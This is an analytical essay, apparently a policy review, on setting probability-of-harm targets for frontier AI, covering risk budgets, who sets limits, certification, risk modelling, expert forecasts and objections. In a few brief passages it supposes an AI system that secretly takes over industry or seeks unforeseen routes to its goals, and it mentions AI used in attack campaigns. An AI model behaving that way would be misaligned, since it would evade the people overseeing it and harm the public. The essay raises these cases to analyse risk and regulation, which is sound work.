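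Those multiples imply that Russell puts the present risk at about 1 in 1,000. The same article reports much higher estimates from company leaders: 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google. Even 10 percent is 10 million times a limit of 1 in 100 million. The comparison is rough because the leaders were estimating the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity, which is broader than extinction, and because a chance over many years cannot be compared directly with a yearly limit.

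Russell's range is also lenient by the nuclear standard he borrows. It is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for a meltdown, although extinction would be far worse. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill about 8 million times as many, so a limit scaled to the number of deaths would be roughly 1 in 80 trillion a year. Nobody could show that a system met that limit. Russell's range is best understood as the minimum that the comparison with nuclear power requires, and the comparison can't provide a precise figure.

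The forum post that lists other industries' limits proposes no number for AI, but argues that we should tolerate a considerably lower risk of extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing. American building standards set limits as low as 1 in 10 million a year for the worst kinds of failure in buildings such as hospitals. The post argues partly that humanity faces no other looming threat that only superintelligent AI could remove. Someone who thinks AI could prevent other catastrophes might reasonably accept a higher limit, so the disagreement is partly about AI's benefits.

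*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a much looser limit: a 1 percent chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. The example, which the paper labels fictional, shows how a target could lead to specific security measures. If ten developers each reached this limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one harm of that size would be nearly 10 percent a year.

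Any strict target would severely limit what regulators could approve if current expert opinion is even roughly right. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 5 percent for all 24 and above 10 percent for five. A regulator who trusted these estimates could approve little under Russell's limit, though whether anyone should trust them is a separate problem.

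### Arguments for a target, and the objections

Koessler and colleagues' main argument is that a probability-of-harm target limits what society cares about, which is the likelihood of harm. A capability threshold can restrict a harmless ability or leave a harmful one unrestricted. It can also be too strict, because companies tend to set thresholds by asking whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, without asking how likely that is. If few criminals can get access to a model, or potential victims have improved their defences, an ability that seems dangerous may add little risk.

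One objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has countless uses, and it seems unfair to hold the supplier responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but reply that courts face the same difficulty whenever they decide how far responsibility extends. A regulator can limit the target to certain harms. Koessler and colleagues think the case for including a harm is strongest when a single event could do great damage and no other company stands between the developer and the harm. A mass-casualty attack planned with a developer's own chatbot would meet both conditions. A biased hiring tool that another firm built on the developer's model might be better left to rules for that firm.

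A target also allows comparison across hazards. Suppose a company's capability thresholds leave a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths from chemical attacks. If the same sum would halve either risk, spending it on reducing the cyberattack risk would prevent a hundred times as many expected deaths. The company could not see this from two separately written capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues concede that it could learn this by estimating the risks without setting a target. The target adds an obligation to act on the estimates.

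Harms are harder to compare when they have no common unit. Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission considered it impossible to put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do set an amount, as when an EU court awarded one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. But few people would accept that 2.5 million such transfers are equivalent to a billion-euro cyberattack. Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by setting separate targets for deaths, economic damage and violations of rights. They would still have to decide how strict each target should be relative to the others, which is a less visible form of the same comparison.

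Valuing benefits is just as contentious. Maritime regulators measured benefit by company revenue and used aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to work out how much revenue should accompany each expected death. If airlines earned $1 billion for every passenger killed, a shipping business with $200 million in revenue could cause at most 0.2 deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that this method would undervalue AI if its main benefits were scientific discoveries that never appear in a developer's revenue. It could also overstate the benefits of an AI company whose revenue came from products of little social value.

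*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company that has not stated its risk tolerance still operates with one. Stating the tolerance as a number lets outsiders check and dispute it, though critics may find it distasteful to put a number on acceptable deaths.

Setting the target in advance also makes it harder for a company to finish a model and then decide that whatever risk it carries is acceptable. The company could still lower its estimate of the risk, however. An early target may prove wrong as people learn more about AI's benefits, so a regulator could review the number on fixed dates, when no particular model is waiting for approval.

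Finally, a target leaves developers free to choose their safeguards. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and a model's risk is 4 in 100,000, the developer must cut the risk by three quarters, but it may do so by filtering answers, checking customers' identities or removing an ability from the model. It has a reason to look for the cheapest method that works, and the rule doesn't become obsolete when somebody invents a better one. But a target is harder to enforce than a rule requiring a particular filter, which an inspector can easily check. To check a claim that three unfamiliar safeguards together cut the risk by 75 percent, the regulator would need specialists to examine the reasoning case by case, and perhaps to make their own estimate.

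Koessler and colleagues conclude that targets should inform decisions without settling them automatically, at least until risk estimates improve.

### Dividing a risk budget

A limit on the risk from each model does not limit the total risk from all models. US spaceflight rules have the same gap because they limit the risk of each launch. Regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and little other risk would have failed the old rule but passes the new one. Under either rule, ten times as many launches can mean ten times as much total risk.

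The alternative is to start from the total and divide it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* describes a developer's risk tolerance as a budget that it can spend on different abilities, for example by allotting more to cyber risks if it wants to build a better programmer. A regulator could do the same for a whole industry. Suppose the chance that frontier AI causes a certain catastrophe must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year, and ten developers each release four models a year. Then

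limit per release = 1/10,000 ÷ (10 × 4) = 2.5 in a million

The division assumes the risks add. For chances this small, independent risks add almost exactly. But if the same few terrorists could use any of the 40 models, the risks overlap and the total is lower than the sum. If attackers can combine one model's strengths with another's, the total may be higher.

The calculation also assumes that each model's risk ends with the year. If people keep using every model for three years, 120 models will be in use at any time, and each can have a yearly risk of only about 0.8 in a million. Nobody can enforce an end date on the use of models whose weights are public.

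An eleventh developer that also plans four releases a year would force the regulator to choose who gives way.

| Regulator's response | Limit per release | Industry total per year | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the newcomer the same limit | 2.5 in a million | 1.1 in 10,000 | the public |
| Divide the budget again | about 2.3 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | the ten existing developers |
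| Make the newcomer buy allowances from the others | 2.5 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | the newcomer |
| Hold back a fifth of the budget from the start | 2 in a million | 0.88 in 10,000 | the ten existing developers, in advance |

Dividing the budget again would put models that were legal last month over the new limit, and their developers would have to add safeguards or withdraw them. A market in allowances would protect the public and reward developers that make safer models, because they could sell the allowances they did not need. But ten established companies could keep out a competitor by refusing to sell. A reserve for newcomers would avoid both problems, but it would run out when the third one arrived.

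Equal shares are only one way to divide the permitted risk. A limit per release would let a developer double its allowance by splitting one release into two, while a limit per company would encourage it to set up subsidiaries. Shares based on the number of users would favour the largest firms. A regulator could instead give larger shares to models with greater benefits, such as those used in medicine, but it would then have to judge those benefits.

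No company can set this budget alone, because its safe share depends on how many other companies there are and what they release. A developer that chose a limit of 2.5 in a million for itself could not be sure that the total would stay below 1 in 10,000.

### Who has the right to choose the number?

Specialists can estimate the chance of an attack, but they can't determine from their expertise how large a chance other people should have to live with. The public also bears most of the consequences. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts found vulnerability to AI risks in nearly every sector but assigned primary responsibility mostly to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. According to the paper, aviation and medicine have the same imbalance but correct for it with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability.

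*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts who should set limits of all kinds for AI. The survey was a joint project of the OECD and researchers at Oxford and GovAI. The experts answered in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set the thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
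| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The distrust of companies is consistent with respondents' agreement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds, which averaged 1.54, the second-highest of the 98 statements. Respondents also wanted more input from academics (1.43) and civil society organisations (1.28) than from the general public (0.66). Some commented that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to leave risk estimates to specialists, but not to exclude the public from deciding how much risk is acceptable.

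The experts gave mild support to justifying a probability-of-harm target by expert opinion (0.63), other industries' limits (0.61) or weighing costs against benefits (0.59), but none to justifying it by the risks people accept in daily life (−0.02). They were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a target should automatically block a release.

The survey measures the opinions of a particular group. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's own network of AI experts, and over 60 percent of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. Agreement on a panel also doesn't settle who would sit on it or how it would handle the disagreements that would probably arise, such as one member proposing 10<sup>-6</sup> and another 10<sup>-11</sup>.

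The legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, put more weight on public authority. They were writing about drafts of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, but their reasoning also applies to frontier models. The Commission's draft required developers to reduce risk "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that risk reduction has to stop somewhere in practice, so someone must judge how much risk is acceptable, and that the draft left this judgement to industry practice and technical standards bodies. They doubt that these bodies have the legitimacy to make it, because their members come mostly from the technology industry and have little experience with human rights.

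Industry practice can also change for commercial reasons. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the amount of AI risk it was willing to accept, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. They accept that Google may have been too cautious before, but object that it did not make the decision in the public interest.

They want regulators to make these judgements, or at least guide them, with input from the people affected. The final Act only partly does this. Teichmann writes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy. Developers make the first choices, and standards bodies and regulators are supposed to work out acceptable levels over time.

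The experts' preference for panels and the lawyers' preference for regulators are compatible. A panel could publish a range of possible targets with the reasons for each, and a legislature or an accountable regulator could then choose one and answer for it. The public would need to see the reasons as well as the target. Participants in the OECD's expert meeting on thresholds warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. Setting a target of "1 in 10,000 a year", for example, means deciding that a certain amount of danger is worth accepting for certain benefits, even though the figure looks like a measurement.

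Russell has asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as NDTV reported from an AI summit. Governments cannot easily set these levels separately for AI. Britain and Switzerland can set very different limits for accidents because a Swiss tunnel mainly endangers people in Switzerland. But if one country limited its AI developers to a 1 in a million yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe and another allowed 1 in 10,000, people in both countries would face a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. People in the stricter country would have no vote on the other country's limit.

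## Can the probability of harm from an AI system be estimated well enough?

How precisely a regulator needs to estimate the probability of harm depends on the target. An estimate is good enough when its whole plausible range lies on one side of the target. Suppose specialists put the yearly chance that an AI model causes a disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. They disagree by a factor of 100, but the model clearly fails to meet a target of 1 in a million. The same estimate would not show whether the model meets a target of 1 in 100, because that target falls within the range.

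The probability of harm is easiest to estimate for AI systems that do one job, because testers can repeat the job and count the failures. It is much harder to estimate for general-purpose models, because the harm depends on how people choose to use them.

### Certifying a system that does one job

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose certifying single-purpose systems in two stages. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. For a car's emergency braking, the conditions might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the camera. The developer then has to show by testing that the failure rate is below the limit.

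The test starts with an image that the system classifies correctly, say as a pedestrian. Testers make many slightly altered copies and, for each one, record the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If those scores follow a bell curve, the testers can calculate how often a wrong answer would score higher than the correct one. They repeat this for many images, average the results and add an error margin, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate without requiring access to the system's inner workings.

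The method relies heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations above the average, and a tester with a thousand altered copies will seldom see a score much more than three above it, so anything beyond that is extrapolation. Levy and Perl require a statistical check that the scores fit the curve, but a thousand scores provide little evidence about its far end. They cite a trial in which the method put a language model's resistance to random typing errors at 94.44 percent, when an exact count gave 94.61 percent. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters if a system fails five times in a hundred, but it is more than a million times as large as a probability of one in a billion.

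The braking example borrows aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Levy and Perl offer it as a proof of concept without measured results, and their own error margin suggests why results at that level would be hard to get. They calculate the margin with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, under which

number of images = ln(1/α) ÷ (2 × margin²)

where α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With α at 1 percent, the developer would need the following numbers of images.

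| Error margin | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion billion |

Testing the number of images in the last row would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their formula is conservative. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a run with no failures would need only about 4.6 billion images. But aviation's limit is per hour, while the test measures failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so the limit per image might have to be much stricter.

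This kind of certification is therefore realistic for limits like 1 in 1,000, under conditions a regulator can list. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which are the main concern with frontier models. It also works poorly for language models. When testers add typing errors to a prompt, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, which invalidates the formal guarantee. Levy and Perl also cite research in which trivial changes of wording or format made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

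### Miles and hours without a failure

A developer can also run the system in the world and count what goes wrong. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A single death would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. A fleet of 2,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take three years to cover 300 million miles. It would need 30 years without a death to show that it was ten times safer than human drivers.

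Those miles are evidence about the software that drove them, on the roads where it drove. A company that updates its software every few months has to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one, which is a judgement. Companies can learn faster from injuries and minor collisions, because these are much more common than deaths, but then they have to assume that minor collisions predict fatal ones in the same way for a machine as for a human driver.

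Flight software has to meet a far stricter limit. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers running day and night. Installing several independently written programs doesn't solve the problem, because their programmers can make the same mistakes, and ruling that out takes just as much testing.

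Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Suppose a person starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate λ, treating all values as equally likely, and then sees it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

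∫ t × e<sup>−λt</sup> × e<sup>−λt</sup> dλ = 1/2

A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failures. A few thousand hours of testing can justify confidence about a billion hours only if there were very strong reasons for confidence before the testing began.

In aviation those reasons come from how developers write the software. The industry's standard requires them to trace every part of a program to a stated requirement, and *Bounding the Black Box* reports no commercial crash attributed to a failure in software certified under that standard. Inspectors can't trace a neural network this way, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote to meet a requirement. An AI developer therefore has to rely more on testing than an aircraft manufacturer does, although testing is the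 weaker kind of evidence for very rare failures.

### From the steps of an attack to a yearly loss

A general-purpose model has no single failure rate to measure. Estimating the harm from it requires a risk model, which sets out the steps from the system's capability to a harm and assigns a probability to each. SaferAI, the non-profit that scored company policies, has developed a method for building such models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* attributes the method to Murray and colleagues (2025) and its application to cyberattacks to Barrett and colleagues.

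The modellers begin with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In one of their nine scenarios, a fairly skilled criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The modellers then split the yearly harm into the number of groups, the number of attempts each group makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They split the chance of success further into the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as getting into the network, gaining an administrator's powers and moving from one machine to the next.

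Next they estimate each quantity for attackers without AI, using historical records where they can. To estimate what AI changes, they use tests that models have already taken, such as Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies paid people to report. Neither test measures harm, so specialists have to judge what the results imply about real attacks. For example, specialists estimate the chance that this kind of group would gain administrator access in this kind of company if it had a model able to solve exercises up to a certain difficulty. Each specialist gives a best guess and a range, discusses the answers with the others and then estimates again. This structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists is called expert elicitation.

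An invented example shows how the parts combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $72 million |

No single input rises by more than 60 percent, but the expected damage more than triples. A capability test that measured only the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

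The figures in such a table vary in quality. A model's test scores are measurements, while the column with AI is almost all judgement. The column without AI comes partly from data, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that estimates of damage vary widely between sources and that few incident records show whether the attackers used AI. It will also become harder to observe attackers who don't use AI, which leaves the comparison without a baseline.

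The table multiplies single numbers, but SaferAI's modellers fit a range of values to each input, draw one value at random from every range, and multiply them. They repeat this thousands of times to see how widely the results spread. The spread depends heavily on whether the errors in the inputs are assumed to be independent. If each of the four inputs in the last column could be three times too high or too low, independent errors would partly cancel, and the result would be uncertain by a factor of about nine either way, from $8 million to about $650 million. If the specialists are too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything at once, the factor is 81, and the range runs from under $1 million to nearly $6 billion. A target of no more than $1 billion would be met if the errors are independent, but the wider range doesn't settle whether it would be met.

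Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls rarely justified. Without that assumption, specialists have to estimate how each pair of inputs varies together. The number of pairs grows from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten, so a more realistic model soon requires more judgements than they can supply.

Time and money also limit the method. The ransomware study took nine cybersecurity specialists, eight weeks and about $10,000 for one scenario. For the other scenarios, SaferAI used language models instead of specialists. When it compared the two on the ransomware scenario, their probability estimates agreed reasonably well, but the language models gave more conservative estimates of the number of attackers and the damage.

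SaferAI found that expected damage from ransomware rises with the capability of the AI that attackers use. The uncertainty also rises, unsurprisingly, because specialists have seen what today's models do but can only imagine what future ones will do. SaferAI's findings about individual steps in an attack are more useful. With the models of late 2025, gaining administrator privileges became easier relative to moving between machines, which became the harder step for attackers. A company could use that finding to decide where to spend its security budget even if the estimate of total damage were badly wrong. Nobody has yet checked SaferAI's estimates against real attacks, and its researchers say that people shouldn't base decisions directly on the figures without further validation.

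### Should specialists estimate the parts or the total?

A simpler procedure is to describe the AI system to specialists and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. Some researchers think this would be more accurate. Specialists can allow for things that a fixed formula leaves out. For example, more criminals will attempt attacks if attacks become more profitable. If companies lose too much money, they will improve their defences, and a government might intervene. Any of these could change the result more than a precise estimate of one step in the chain would. Specialists who have seen detailed reports on a new model also know far more about it than two test scores convey.

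SaferAI's researchers reply that people find narrow questions easier to answer, and they cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting up a question produced better estimates. When specialists answer a broad question, each may have a different attack in mind, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or interpreted the question differently. Splitting up the question also shows where the risk comes from, and therefore which safeguard would reduce it most.

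The fact that specialists agree more readily on narrow questions is a weak argument for splitting an estimate into steps. If they agree about every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The modeller settles that disagreement by choosing a formula, so the published range will look narrower than the specialists' real uncertainty.

Neither side has tested the two procedures against each other on AI risks. SaferAI would like to use both, checking the detailed estimate against the direct one. If multiplying the steps gives $70 million but specialists asked directly say $700 million, the formula probably omits something they consider important. Even if the detailed estimate is no more accurate, it lets a regulator who doubts a developer's total examine and dispute a particular step, which a single figure does not.

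### Networks of causes

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to model the connections between steps that simply multiplying the probabilities of the steps leaves out. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes.

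Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords. Suppose criminals use AI to write 60 percent of such messages, and that a recipient falls for 10 percent of the AI-written ones and 4 percent of the rest. (These figures are invented.) Then

chance that a message succeeds = 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 4% = 7.6%

Modellers can also use the network to reason from an outcome to its likely cause. If a message has succeeded, the chance that criminals used AI to write it is 6 ÷ 7.6, or about 79 percent. Investigators who find that AI was used in a different share of successful attacks can correct the inputs, which changes every figure that depends on them. Modellers can add defences to the network, such as a filter that catches AI-written messages less often than ordinary ones.

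Such corrections matter because the inputs go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. He directed the work himself. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. An estimate of AI's contribution based on the first case would have been far too low for the second.

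The SaferAI and Berkeley methods both use Bayesian networks. SaferAI starts from a particular attack and estimates the damage in dollars. The Berkeley method, by Jackson and colleagues, starts from the whole system of attackers and defenders and aims to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a limit at which a regulator would act, for instance by ordering an audit or a pause. It helps with questions about defence but needs many more inputs. An effect with three yes-or-no causes requires eight probabilities, and one with ten causes requires 1,024. A standard Bayesian network also can't represent feedback loops, which are a large part of cybersecurity. For example, attacks lead to better defences, which lead to new attacks.

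### What carries over from nuclear engineering

Both methods come from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers developed to estimate the probability of rare failures. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published the first large study of this kind in 1975. There had been too few reactor meltdowns to calculate a rate, but engineers had failure records for pumps, valves and power supplies. They worked out which combinations of component failures would cause a meltdown and calculated the probability of each combination.

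Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if both of its pumps fail, and each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both pumps in a year is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a power cut that would stop both pumps, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 900. Nearly all the risk then comes from the power cut, which an engineer who studied each pump separately would miss.

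Probabilistic risk assessment doesn't transfer easily to AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*) point out that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in a way that engineers left out of their failure diagrams, because it can look for new ways to reach its goal. The researchers compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

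The adapted method replaces the list of parts with a list of the AI system's features. Assessors go through what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which areas of society it could affect, and ask how each could lead to harm. They trace the consequences forward from a feature and work backwards from a harm to the features that would make it possible. Working in both directions makes them less likely to consider only dangers that are already widely discussed.

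Assessors then place each harm in broad bands of likelihood and severity, write down their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. The likelihood bands typically span a factor of ten, because Wisakanto and colleagues think more precise figures would be unjustified for events with little or no history.

A range of estimates can still be enough for a decision. If assessors put a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, the system fails a limit of 1 in 100,000 and passes a limit of 1 in 100. The result is uncertain only if the limit falls inside the range. But the range is a judgement, and a developer who wants to pass has a reason to choose the lower of two defensible ranges. The written assumptions help prevent this only if someone independent reads them.

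### How far the experts disagree

The largest body of expert estimates concerns biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test on troubleshooting virus experiments.

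A later survey by the same institute found wide disagreement among 77 people who also made predictions about the laboratory trial with novices. Their median estimate was again 0.3 percent, for an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. But a quarter said 0.005 percent or less and a quarter said 1 percent or more, so even the middle half of the estimates differed by up to a factor of 200. With a limit of 0.1 percent a year, the regulator's decision would depend on which specialists it consulted. The limit would also have to exclude the risk that exists without AI, because these estimates include laboratory accidents and attacks in which AI plays no part.

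In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists on the test, which most participants in the earlier study hadn't expected until after 2030. Their conditional forecasts implied a risk of about 1.5 percent once that happened, but the later survey, taken after o3's result, still had a median of 0.3 percent. The two groups had different members and slightly different questions, so the gap doesn't prove that anybody was inconsistent. But it suggests that a regulator should be careful with forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be that", which would be needed to turn a capability threshold into a probability.

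The trial was a rare chance to compare specialists' predictions with a result. With AI, 5.2 percent of novices completed the core tasks, whereas the median respondent had predicted 27 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Virologists predicted 40 percent and the practised forecasters 16 percent, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. Specialists thus underestimated AI on the written test and overestimated it in the laboratory, so a regulator can't correct their estimates by shifting them all in one direction.

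When 65 of the respondents learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range of estimates narrowed notably. By then the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the agreement may be imitation, which would narrow the range without making the estimates more accurate.

An estimate of expected harm can depend heavily on judgement. GovAI's report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers an AI system that enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, an increase equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year. These figures imply that the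 average epidemic would kill about 2 million people. The estimate draws on past cases and comparisons with similar events, but few past attacks help to predict the death toll, which affects the result as much as the probability does. Other specialists and forecasters who reviewed the report arrived at similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

Forecasts of wider catastrophes depend strongly on how fast AI develops. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

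| By the end of | If AI progresses slowly until 2030 | If AI progresses rapidly until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts agreed more closely with practised forecasters about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecaster gave 70 percent, and members of the public gave 35 percent.

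The estimates furthest from these come from individuals. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Harford compares this with AI-generated forecasts from a new project, which put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction afterwards, but the project also forecasts losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people could observe and score. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks if those forecasts prove accurate.

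### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say the probability of harm from AI cannot be estimated well enough to inform policy, at least for human extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a dependable theory, or personal judgement. Car insurers have past cases, though their estimates may vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they compare. Astronomers have both past cases and a theory for asteroids, because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither. People have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animals and with the industrial revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent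 system or lose control of it.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for public policy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and it shouldn't base the restriction on a belief that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor also think putting a number on a vague fear makes it look like the result of a tested method.

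They acknowledge that their objection is limited. They approve of quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the panel that produced the table above. The objection is strongest against a target like Stuart Russell's limit on the chance of extinction, because no conceivable record could confirm that a developer had met it. It is much weaker for cybercrime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, and the panel's experts forecast $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Anyone will be able to check those forecasts when the FBI publishes its next report. Epidemics are an intermediate case because there are some past epidemics to learn from, but few were deliberate.

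An essay in Breakthrough Journal makes a similar argument from the perspective of environmental policy. It recommends examining the paths to a catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind claims that look precise. It discusses a RAND study that found extinction by nuclear war implausible because there aren't enough warheads, but extinction by AI-driven heating of the climate plausible. The essay objects that an AI system able to secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet could also build more warheads. This criticism is fair, and it was possible only because RAND had set out its steps. Risk models also set out their assumptions for others to check, so the essay's complaint applies more to a probability of doom stated without a model than to the methods of SaferAI or Wisakanto and colleagues.

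Supporters of probability-of-harm targets for AI often reply that nuclear regulators also started with poor estimates. American regulators originally argued that even the worst reactor accident would harm nobody, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was sufficiently unlikely, which required estimating its probability. Critics attacked the 1975 study of reactor risk so heavily that the NRC withdrew its support for part of it in early 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened weeks later. It developed from the kind of minor failures that the study had identified as a larger source of risk than dramatic ones.

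The nuclear precedent shows that a poor estimate can direct attention to the right place, but AI estimates may not improve as nuclear ones did. Nuclear engineers could keep collecting failure records for pumps and valves that changed little over decades, while an AI developer replaces its models within months. There may be enough cybersecurity incidents to correct the estimates in time, but the rarest catastrophes may never provide enough data.

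Another reply is that a regulator who sets a capability threshold instead of a probability target is also guessing how much risk remains below the threshold, and that guess is just as uncertain because the same evidence is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation applies equally to that guess. Stating the guess as a figure is an improvement only if the regulator also gives the range. A regulator who announced "0.3 percent" for the outbreak risk, without adding that a quarter of respondents said 0.005 percent or less, would be doing what Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

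How much the unreliability matters also depends on what the estimate is for. Specialists in the first biological study estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the yearly chance of a large epidemic would be 1.25 percent without new safeguards. The chance would fall to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, these safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. At the GovAI report's implied value of $12 million per death, preventing them would be worth about $10 billion a year.

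In that world, safeguards that cost $50 million a year would be worth having even if the specialists had overstated the benefit a hundredfold. At $5 billion a year, they would be worth having only if the specialists had overstated it by no more than a factor of two, and nothing in their record suggests they are that accurate. The study's safeguards also included a ban on releasing the weights of frontier models, which would heavily burden people who use open models and have done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same restriction as their example of a policy that needs a better justification than a forecast.

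## How can the two kinds of rule be combined?

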